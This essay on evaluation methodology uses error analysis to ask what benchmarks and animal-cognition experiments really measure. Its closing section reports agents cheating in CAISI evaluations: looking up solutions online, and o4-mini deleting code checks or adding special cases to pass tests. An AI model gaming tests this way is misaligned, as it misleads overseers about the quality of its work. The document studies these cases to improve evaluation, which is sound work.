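Planting a shortcut in a language model's training gives less certainty. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training problems in which a hidden signal always agrees with the correct answer, and test problems in which it doesn't. The researchers measure accuracy on the test problems and a "shortcut rate", which tracks how closely the answers follow the signal. If the correct digit is 3 and the signal is 7, an error chosen at random from the nine wrong digits would be 7 only 11% of the time. But the model may not have learned the planted shortcut. The researchers infer which rule it learned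 from its errors, so the experiment can't independently measure how reliably errors reveal the rule.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trains models on problems with planted hints and counts an answer as a shortcut if it is right with the hint and wrong without it. This test can miss many shortcuts. If a model always copies the hint but could have solved 60% of the problems without it, the test would label only the other 40% as shortcuts.

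Some tools that look inside a model estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports that in earlier tests with planted shortcuts, these tools worked better for some types of shortcut than for others and were very sensitive to their settings. To compare inspecting a model's internals with reading its errors, researchers would first need to confirm, by directly changing the internals, that the model uses a planted cue. They could then give the model's answers to analysts who had not been told about the cue and count how often the analysts identified it.

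Researchers sometimes know part of a model's mechanism and can partly check its errors against it. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, randomly disturbed the parameters of LLaVA 1.6 and compared its mistakes in naming 175 pictures with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke. The model has no stage for assembling the sounds of words, so the researchers expected it to match the patients on errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not on errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

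For six of eight types of response, including correct ones, pictures that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for the patients too, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were only about 0.1 for sound-alike words and for invented words unrelated to the target, because of the missing stage.

However, one of the six matching error types was invented words that resemble the target. In the leading theory of word production, these errors arise at the sound stage, which LLaVA lacks. Yang and colleagues made no firm prediction about them, because such errors might also arise at an earlier stage. If the theory is right about the patients, they and LLaVA made the same kind of error on the same pictures for different reasons.

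Changing a system's internals can also mislead, even when people understand the system completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a simple computer chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Each of these performs a tiny step in general operations, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are specialized for that game. An attention head that makes a model answer more like a person may also have a more general function, and researchers would have to study it on other tasks to find out what that is.

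## When several explanations fit the errors, which should be preferred?

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to do it on purpose. This history can explain the behavior without assuming that the dog understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, which researchers now call Morgan's Canon. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

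In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick finds four versions of the rule in use. The table applies each one to a dog whose behavior could be explained either by trial and error or by an understanding of latches.

| Version | What a researcher should do |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Never explain the behavior by anything in the dog's mind |
| Conservative | Conclude that the dog used trial and error, until new evidence shows otherwise |
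| Restraining | Refuse to conclude that the dog understands latches, but leave the question open if necessary |
| Cautionary | Remember that earlier researchers often overlooked trial and error |

The lower explanation is usually associative learning, where an animal links events that occur together or repeats actions that brought a reward. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) asked 210 researchers whether the Canon is important for interpreting results. About 39% agreed somewhat and 32% strongly, though 16 people wrote criticisms or reservations. According to *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a later survey led by Konstantinos Voudouris shows that researchers still value the Canon but apply it less dogmatically than they once did.

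### Is the lower explanation more likely?

Many researchers defend the Canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, but Morgan did not. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and pointed out that it is often simplest to explain an animal's behavior as one would explain a person's.

Different measures of simplicity can also conflict. Suppose people and chimpanzees behave the same way when solving a problem. If both have the same sophisticated ability, it may have evolved only once, in a common ancestor. If chimpanzees rely on something more basic, two mechanisms must have evolved separately. The first explanation assumes a more complicated chimpanzee mind but fewer evolutionary changes. An associative explanation may also require many assumptions about what the animal has experienced.

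A better defense is that associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish, so most animals could use it on a new task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irina Mikhalevich objects that this reasoning can be circular. If researchers attribute every undecided case to associative learning, it will seem more widespread than the evidence shows.

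The plausibility of a higher ability also depends on the species. Fitzpatrick accepts that fruit flies' brains are probably too small for them to think about their own thoughts. It is harder to justify assuming that chimpanzees can't do this, because they are closely related to humans, who can.

Probability theory can't settle the matter either. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober compares the problem to guessing how many apples are in a basket. The basket is always at least as likely to hold one or more apples as two or more, but that doesn't make exactly one more likely than exactly two. Similarly, if every animal that thinks about minds also thinks about the physical world, then at least as many animals must think about the physical world as about minds. But that gives no reason to suppose that a particular animal thinks only about the physical world. Researchers would need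 evidence of how common each kind of mind is, and they are supposed to be able to apply the Canon before they have that evidence.

Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that skeptics have to justify treating the skeptical explanation as the starting point, and that calling it the null hypothesis doesn't justify this.

The wrong default can also delay discoveries. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing. A simpler explanation during that time was that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted the lowest available explanation at the start.

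Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers accept an explanation only if the evidence favors it over the alternatives, whether higher or lower. Cecilia Heyes takes a similar position in *Simple minds*, where she warns against both "association-blindness", or failing to consider associative learning, and "simple-mindedness", or assuming that it is always the right explanation. On either view, if the evidence doesn't favor one explanation over another, researchers should prefer neither. The Restraining Canon is half right, because it stops researchers from claiming a higher ability too early but not a lower one.

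### Reading minds or reading behavior

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Much of the later dispute was about experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000 and 2001, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. If an opaque barrier hid a piece of food from the dominant animal, the low-ranking one tended to go for that piece. It showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. It also took food more often if the dominant animal had been absent when the experimenters put it down.

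Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 that such results can't show that chimpanzees think about what others see. A chimpanzee can't observe what another animal sees, so it would have to infer this from things it can observe, such as a barrier between the other animal and the food. But it could also have a rule that predicts what the other animal will do directly from those observations. A chimpanzee using only that rule would make the same choices and mistakes as one that thinks about what others see.

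Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied that theory of mind explains all the experiments at once, while behavior rules require a new rule for each. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers added that these rules "predict" results only after researchers have found them. Starzak and Gray made the same charge against associative explanations, which they said "can be constructed post-hoc for every experimental outcome". This charge is serious, and it is also why an examiner should name a suspected shortcut before looking at the errors.

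But supporters of theory of mind have also adjusted their explanations after the fact. When chimpanzees failed some tests, researchers blamed unnatural conditions or poor design rather than a missing ability. They may have been right, but such an explanation needs a new experiment to support it, just as a new behavior rule does.

Sober turns the argument from unity into a calculation. He uses a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

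score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable values

Suppose experimenters run 20 trials in each of six conditions, with these invented results.

| Condition | Did the dominant animal see the food? | Low-ranking animal took it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque barrier | No | 14 of 20 |
| No opaque barrier | Yes | 8 of 20 |
| Transparent barrier | Yes | 7 of 20 |
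| No transparent barrier | Yes | 9 of 20 |
| Dominant absent when food was placed | No | 16 of 20 |
| Dominant present when food was placed | Yes | 8 of 20 |

The mind-reading explanation needs two adjustable values: how often the animal takes food the dominant one has seen, and how often it takes food the dominant one hasn't seen. Separate behavior rules need six values, one for each condition. The rules fit slightly better, making the results about 1.6 times as probable, but they would have to make the results about 55 times as probable to offset the four extra values. The mind-reading explanation therefore scores higher.

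This calculation counts only against a skeptic whose explanation needs separate rules. A single rule, such as "dominant animals fight for food that has been in their line of sight", covers all six conditions with two values and gets the same score as mind reading. Sober doesn't claim to have tested the best possible behavior rule. His calculation shows when an explanation's unity should count as evidence for it, but it doesn't refute Povinelli and Vonk's main argument.

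Later experiments were harder to explain with behavior rules. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes ravens that had looked through a peephole themselves. When they later heard recordings of another raven in the next compartment and the peephole was available, they hid food as quickly as if they could see another bird there. When they heard a raven but there was no peephole, they took longer and made more improvements to their hiding places. They couldn't see another bird, so they could not have been responding to its gaze. A skeptic would need a rule connecting peepholes and raven calls to theft, and would have to explain how the ravens acquired it.

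Other researchers have found that great apes anticipate where someone with a false belief about an object's location will search for it. Such results have ruled out some behavior rules but haven't ended the dispute. *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge* (Salay, 2022) recounts Povinelli and Henley's 2020 argument that many studies of complex cognition suffer from a theoretical confusion. They challenged researchers to say what mechanism would produce the ability they are testing for. This demand is reasonable because "theory of mind" alone doesn't predict which mistakes an animal will make, and a proposed mechanism might.

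### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing circle

Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a dispute in infant research in which scientists with rival explanations kept testing each other's work. In a 2007 study led by J. K. Hamlin, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. When infants could reach for one of the two, they almost always chose the triangle. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that infants prefer those who help.

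In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill, but never bounced in the scenes with the hinderer. They made new versions of the scenes in which the two explanations predicted different choices.

| Scenes in which the circle bounced | Choice if infants prefer helpers | Choice if infants like bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| Helper only | Helper | Helper |
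| Hinderer only | Helper | Hinderer |
| Both | Helper | No preference |

The infants' choices matched the last column. In 2015 Hamlin responded with new experiments suggesting that Scarf's scenes differed in subtle ways that could have kept infants from recognizing that the circle was trying to reach the top. If so, those infants had not seen any helping, and they might have chosen based on bouncing only because they had nothing else to go on.

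In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant difference between choices of the helper and the hinderer, so the preference researchers had spent years explaining may not exist. The result is strong evidence against the 2007 conclusion, but it doesn't automatically favor the bouncing explanation. If the circle still bounced only for the helper in the replication, infants who like bouncing should have chosen the helper too.

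### An inflated picture of people

Cameron Buckner thinks researchers often judge animals against a standard that people don't meet. He calls this "anthropofabulation", which means treating people as the measure of intelligence while exaggerating how intelligent they are. For example, researchers may conclude that an animal lacks insight because it responds to cues in its surroundings, without checking whether people also rely on such cues to solve similar problems. Sara Shettleworth, who generally favors simpler explanations of animal behavior, agrees that simple and unconscious processes also account for much of what people do.

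The remedy is to give people the same test. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that researchers sometimes do this and then ignore the result. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, six language models identified 85% to 97% of the news sources that the rating company NewsGuard had marked as unreliable. Ordinary people did about as well as chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' success as an imitation of judgment, and said the people failed because they relied on different indicators.

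Gilestro is right that this applies two standards. But the models' training data may have included NewsGuard's ratings or articles that discuss them, which is a reason for caution that doesn't apply to most of the people. A fairer test would again include people, but would use news sites that appeared after the models' training ended.

### Memorized text as the default

For language models, the usual alternative explanation to ability is memorized text rather than conditioning. Mitchell also mentions "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for assembling an answer from similar questions in the training data without having the general ability. A model could do this even if it had never seen the test question. But almost any solvable problem resembles an earlier one in some way, so a skeptic can define "similar" loosely enough to explain any correct answer, much as a defender of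 conditioning can always suppose another past reward.

Gilestro calls this kind of reasoning the mimicry trap. A critic falls into it by defining real intelligence so that some group can't qualify, and then dismissing whatever its members do as imitation. Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman whose poems appeared in 1773 after eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and confirmed that she wrote them. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the moral situations can't be compared, and that only the form of the argument is similar.

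Gilestro calls the objection that a model may have seen the answers "unfalsifiable by design", because a critic can raise it against any success. Gilestro adds that nobody discounts an expert's knowledge for having come from books. But examiners do discount a student's score if the student saw the exam paper beforehand, because seeing the test is different from reading about the subject.

Gilestro's own evidence also shows that researchers can investigate the objection that a model memorized its answers. In 2026 Feng and colleagues ran a system built on Google's Gemini on 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. It produced five seemingly new solutions that mathematicians confirmed as correct. The researchers checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved a solution, and acknowledged that it might have absorbed one indirectly. They treated memorization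 as a hypothesis to test, as Gilestro thinks skeptics should.

Gilestro offers a checklist for recognizing the trap. Its most useful question is what evidence would change the critic's mind. Gilestro also lists objecting to how a system works, instead of what it does, as a warning sign, but such objections can be sound. Pfungst's whole case against Clever Hans was about how the horse got its answers, and it was good science because Pfungst could predict which wrong answer Hans would give.

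Gilestro also argues that models are too small to work by memory. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text at least 4,000, so the model can't have stored all of it. Memorization therefore can't fully explain what the model does, but it could still explain one test score, because the 14,042 questions of MMLU, at 500 characters each, would need about 7 megabytes, or 0.005% of the model's size.

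The best way to test for memorization is to remove the opportunity for it. Animal researchers have done the same with conditioning. In the 1980s Euan Macphail claimed that associative learning can explain all intelligent behavior in animals. Bastos and Taylor answer partly with experiments on newly hatched birds, which had no relevant experience to learn from. Ducklings that had imprinted on two identical objects preferred other identical pairs to mismatched ones, even when the objects were new. New test questions do the same for a language model, provided they are as hard as the old ones and nobody could have published them before the model's training ended.

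Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions on a public test right. If it has the ability, it should also get about 90% of new questions right. If it memorized many of the answers, it would get fewer new questions right, say 50%. A result of 17 out of 20 on the new questions then favors ability by about 175 to 1, while 13 out of 20 favors memorization by about 38 to 1. A skeptic who starts at odds of 9 to 1 for memorization should, after seeing 17 right answers, move to odds of about 19 to 1 for ability. Strong initial skepticism is reasonable for an old, widely copied test, as long as a result like this can overturn it. It is much harder to justify for questions written last week.

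Sometimes people have to act before they can run such a test. Jonathan Birch argues that when research on animals will guide policy, the standard of evidence should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The same applies to AI models. A hospital should want strong evidence that a model's diagnoses don't depend on cases it memorized, because the hospital's patients won't be among those cases. Someone checking whether a model can break into computer systems has less reason to dismiss the model's successes as memorized, since a memorized attack may work just as well.

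## What have error analyses shown about what benchmarks measure?

A model can fail a math problem written in Thai because it misreads the Thai or because it can't do the math. Developers cite scores on translated problems as evidence that their models handle many languages. If nearly all the failures come from math errors, the scores are poor evidence of how well the models handle those languages.

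### Math problems in eleven languages

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) examined two multilingual benchmarks. MT-AIME24 consists of translated problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. INCLUDE has multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge, taken from local sources rather than translated. The researchers sorted by hand all the errors that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking made across 11 languages.

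On MT-AIME24, most errors were faulty reasoning or arithmetic, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. On INCLUDE, most were wrong facts, including over 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese. Four other models gave similar results. Misunderstood questions rarely accounted for more than 25% of their errors on MT-AIME24 or 10% on INCLUDE.

This is good evidence that strong models' scores on these tests differ mainly for reasons other than language. The tests still require language, since a model that couldn't read Thai would fail nearly every Thai problem. But once every model reads well enough, reading ability no longer explains the differences in their scores.

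The 100% figure is less reliable than it looks. The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, so a model that solves 24 in Thai leaves six errors to sort. Even if none of the six comes from a misreading, the true share of errors caused by misreading could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. A misreading can also look like bad reasoning. If a model takes "at least" for "at most", its next step will be wrong, and a person sorting the errors might classify this as a reasoning failure. Giving the model the same problems in English would be a better check, because failures caused by language should then mostly disappear.

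Skorobogat and colleagues add that the failures happen in English, because models usually reason in English whatever the language of the question. Qwen mostly did so on MT-AIME24, but on INCLUDE it always reasoned in the language of the question, so this argument doesn't apply to its errors there.

They also built a test that depends more on language. A model translates an English passage through four languages in turn and back into English, and another model grades how much of the meaning survived. Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed 80% of the time on routes through widely used languages, but only 0.5% on a route through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. The model had serious trouble with some languages, even though most of its errors on MT-AIME24 were mathematical. The route exaggerates its weakness in any one language, because errors accumulate with each translation. If each of the five translations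 had an 80% chance of preserving the meaning, only 33% of passages would keep their meaning to the end.

### What scores alone can tell

Skorobogat and colleagues also compared total scores for three models, each with and without reasoning. Rankings on MT-AIME24 correlated at 0.94 with rankings on the 2025 AIME in English, but at −0.09 with ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. Six results are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction. More convincingly, the reasoning versions scored over 20 percentage points higher on MT-AIME24, but users rated them about the same or lower.

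Kearns describes two standard correlation checks. Tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a language test ranks models almost exactly as a math test does, it seems to fail the second check. But most benchmarks rank models similarly, partly because newer models tend to be better at everything.

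Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how benchmark scores correlate on a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. A high correlation between a language test and a math test is therefore weak evidence by itself, although Skorobogat and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing models of similar strength.

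Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools, measure anything beyond general ability. The first test used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If the economic benchmarks measured something of their own, they should have shared a factor that the others lacked. Zhu found no such factor under a rule set in advance. One general factor was enough, even after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

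In the second test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A model's average score explained 77% of the variation, while three factors together explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its uncertainty interval excluded zero.

The structural test therefore suggests one ability, while the predictive test suggests more than one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because with 96 models a second factor must be large to stand out from noise, while a weaker pattern can still improve predictions. The gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. With the original methods, the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The predictive result is some evidence that a single number misses some of the differences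 between models, but it doesn't establish that the economic benchmarks measure a separate economic ability.

Neither test uses individual answers, so neither can show why two benchmarks rank models alike. If several benchmarks require models to call software tools, for example, a model that formats those calls badly would do poorly on all of them, and the benchmarks would correlate for that reason. Someone could find the cause by reading the failed runs, but not from the total scores.

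### An argument against contamination

Researchers have also used errors to defend a result. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models. On 115 of the problems, small models beat large ones by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim argues that large models write too much and introduce errors along the way. A rival explanation is contamination, meaning the small models might have memorized the answers to those problems.

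To argue against contamination, Hakim sorted 100 of the large models' failures by hand. Long, wrong arguments, which Hakim calls over-reasoning, made up 41% to 82% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Suspiciously short wrong answers made up 12% to 24%. Hakim reasons that a model that had memorized a benchmark would recall the right answer or give a brief, evasive one, so the long arguments count against memorization.

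Memorization probably doesn't predict long wrong arguments. A model usually gets a question right when it has memorized the answer, so a sample of failures leaves out most of the memorized items. On questions it hasn't memorized, a contaminated model should fail much as any other model does, sometimes with a long and bad argument. If its training data included worked solutions, it might even write a long answer that partly reproduces one of them. Long wrong arguments are about as probable with contamination as without it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

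Another problem is that Hakim sorted the large models' failures, which would reveal little about whether the small models won by memorizing answers. Evidence of that would be in the small models' successes. On two of the five benchmarks, at least a third of the failures fitted neither category.

In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Hakim told seven of the models to keep their answers short on the 115 problems. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' fell by about 3 points. This is good evidence that long answers were hurting the large models. It doesn't fully exclude memorization, because a short answer might also make it easier to recite something memorized. But accuracy fell for both groups when they had to give only the final answer, which would be surprising if they were just reciting. A direct test would be to change the names and numbers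 in the 115 problems and check whether the small models kept their lead.

### Letting a model sort the failures

One person can read 100 short answers, but the record of a single agent's run can be more than 10,000 lines long. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the records. Their benchmark puts the model being tested in a simulated world with unusual physical laws, such as gravity from invisible particles. The model chooses experiments, observes how the particles move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts their motion.

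For eleven of the worlds, the researchers analyzed every run in which either of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did not predict accurately enough. Claude Opus 4.7 read the record of each run and wrote a short summary of what had gone wrong. In a second pass, it read the summary and chose one main cause from seven that the researchers had written in advance.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 (30 failures) | GPT-5.5 (20 failures) |
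|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments did not separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program did not match the stated reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped at the wrong time | 3 | 0 |

These causes affect what the score means. In one world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right force law, but their programs failed when a particle passed straight through the center, where the force becomes infinite. If the claim is about discovering laws, handling that case is an auxiliary demand. Counting all failures of this type as successes would raise GPT-5.5's success rate on predictions from 64% to 78%, but Opus 4.7's only from 45% to 49%.

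That calculation depends on the labels being right. The fixed list has no entry for "something else", so a failure with an unlisted cause still gets one of the seven labels. The list also allows only one main cause per run, although Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that some runs had two. And because the second pass works mainly from the summary, a mistake in the summary can carry over into the label.

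In a second list from the same analysis, Opus 4.7 recorded the stage at which each run went wrong. It marked 8 runs as never having considered the right class of hypothesis, but it gave 15 runs the very similar label at the top of the table. In some of those 15 runs, the model may have considered the right idea and then dropped it. Still, the number of failures that seem to come from a lack of ideas nearly doubles depending on which list is used, which is a reason for caution.

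Opus 4.7 was also judging both its own failures and a rival model's. Its judgments of its own failures might have been too lenient or too harsh, or one model's records might have contained more written reasoning to criticize. Wiemann and colleagues released the output of every run so that others can check it, but they did not report how often people agreed with the labels.

To check such labels, at least two people should sort the same runs separately, without seeing the classifier's choices or, if possible, the models' names. How often they agree indicates how clear the categories are, and a classifier can't be expected to do much better. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree on about 19% of runs, so agreement on 60% would give a kappa of about 0.5.

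The checkers should also calculate agreement separately for each model, because a classifier that misreads only GPT-5.5's runs could create a difference that isn't there. Errors that are equally frequent for both models mostly make a real difference harder to see. As a further check, they can include failures whose cause is already known, as LeGris and colleagues did with their faulty programs.

### What evaluators publish

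Experts disagree about categories too. Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers classify the 445 benchmark articles in their survey, and a second person classified 46 of the articles again. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa that assumes every option is equally likely by chance. On a question with two options, that would mean giving the same answer 76% of the time. The survey's percentages are therefore more reliable as a rough guide to common practice than as exact counts.

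In a survey of benchmark articles, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with people. About 41% scored answers only by exact match, which gives a nearly correct answer the same score as a nonsensical one. One of the survey's eight recommendations is that benchmark makers analyze common failures and check whether these come from something other than the ability being tested.

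Outsiders can analyze a model's errors only if they can see its individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces these answers, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the score. Some large collections publish them, but in formats that are hard to combine. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive with over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. Each record can hold the original question, the exact input to the model, and the model's settings, response and score.

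These records would let other researchers count lures, compare which questions two models miss, or find wrongly marked answers. They would not always be sufficient, because the number of models per dataset in OpenEval ranges from 11 to 252, and 11 is too few to estimate question difficulty well. Publishing questions with their answers also makes contamination more likely. The paper considers this problem manageable compared with the harm of relying on poorly tested claims. Releasing a representative part of a test and keeping the rest private would avoid some of the risk.

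### Shortcuts in successful runs

A list of errors omits shortcuts that worked. In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported cheating it had found in transcripts of its own earlier tests of AI agents. It used a language model to search the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported.

Some agents looked up the answer instead of working it out. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges in which the solver must obtain a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 got the string from online solutions in three cases, and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

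Some models passed the automatic check without doing the task. On five of 498 SWE-bench Verified problems, o4-mini passed by removing checks from the code or adding special cases that were unlikely to work as a real fix. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular security flaw, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially designed request, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding.

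The effect on scores varied. o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified would barely change, because five problems out of 498 make up one percentage point. But CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found a way around the intended flaw in at least three of them, which could add 20 percentage points to a score. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases, so the true effects could be larger.

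Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench string from hints in the task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded, so guessing did not raise their scores. The wrong guesses are evidence that the models often try shortcuts, but not that a model lacked hacking ability, since it may have guessed only after its other methods failed.

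Whether a trick counts as cheating depends partly on the instructions, just as solution hacking depends on what a problem is meant to test. CAISI's original CVE-Bench instructions didn't require the model to use the specified flaw, so GPT-4o broke no stated rule when it overloaded the server instead. CAISI has since added that rule. It also removed models' internet access in coding tests and limited it in hacking tests.

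CAISI's advice on automatic review also applies to error analysis. CAISI started with automatic reviewers that flagged too much, used people's judgments to refine the rules, and combined results from several models. The reviewers were also more reliable when given the intended solution for comparison. However, they may flag sound but unexpected solutions, so people still need to check flagged cases. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later paper, written with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, that gives steps for building and validating such tools.

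Transcripts can also reveal failures that are weak evidence about ability. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses a hacking task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if someone got around its refusals should exclude those runs or repeat them in a way that avoids the refusal. The refusals should count in the score if the claim is about what ordinary users can get the model to do.
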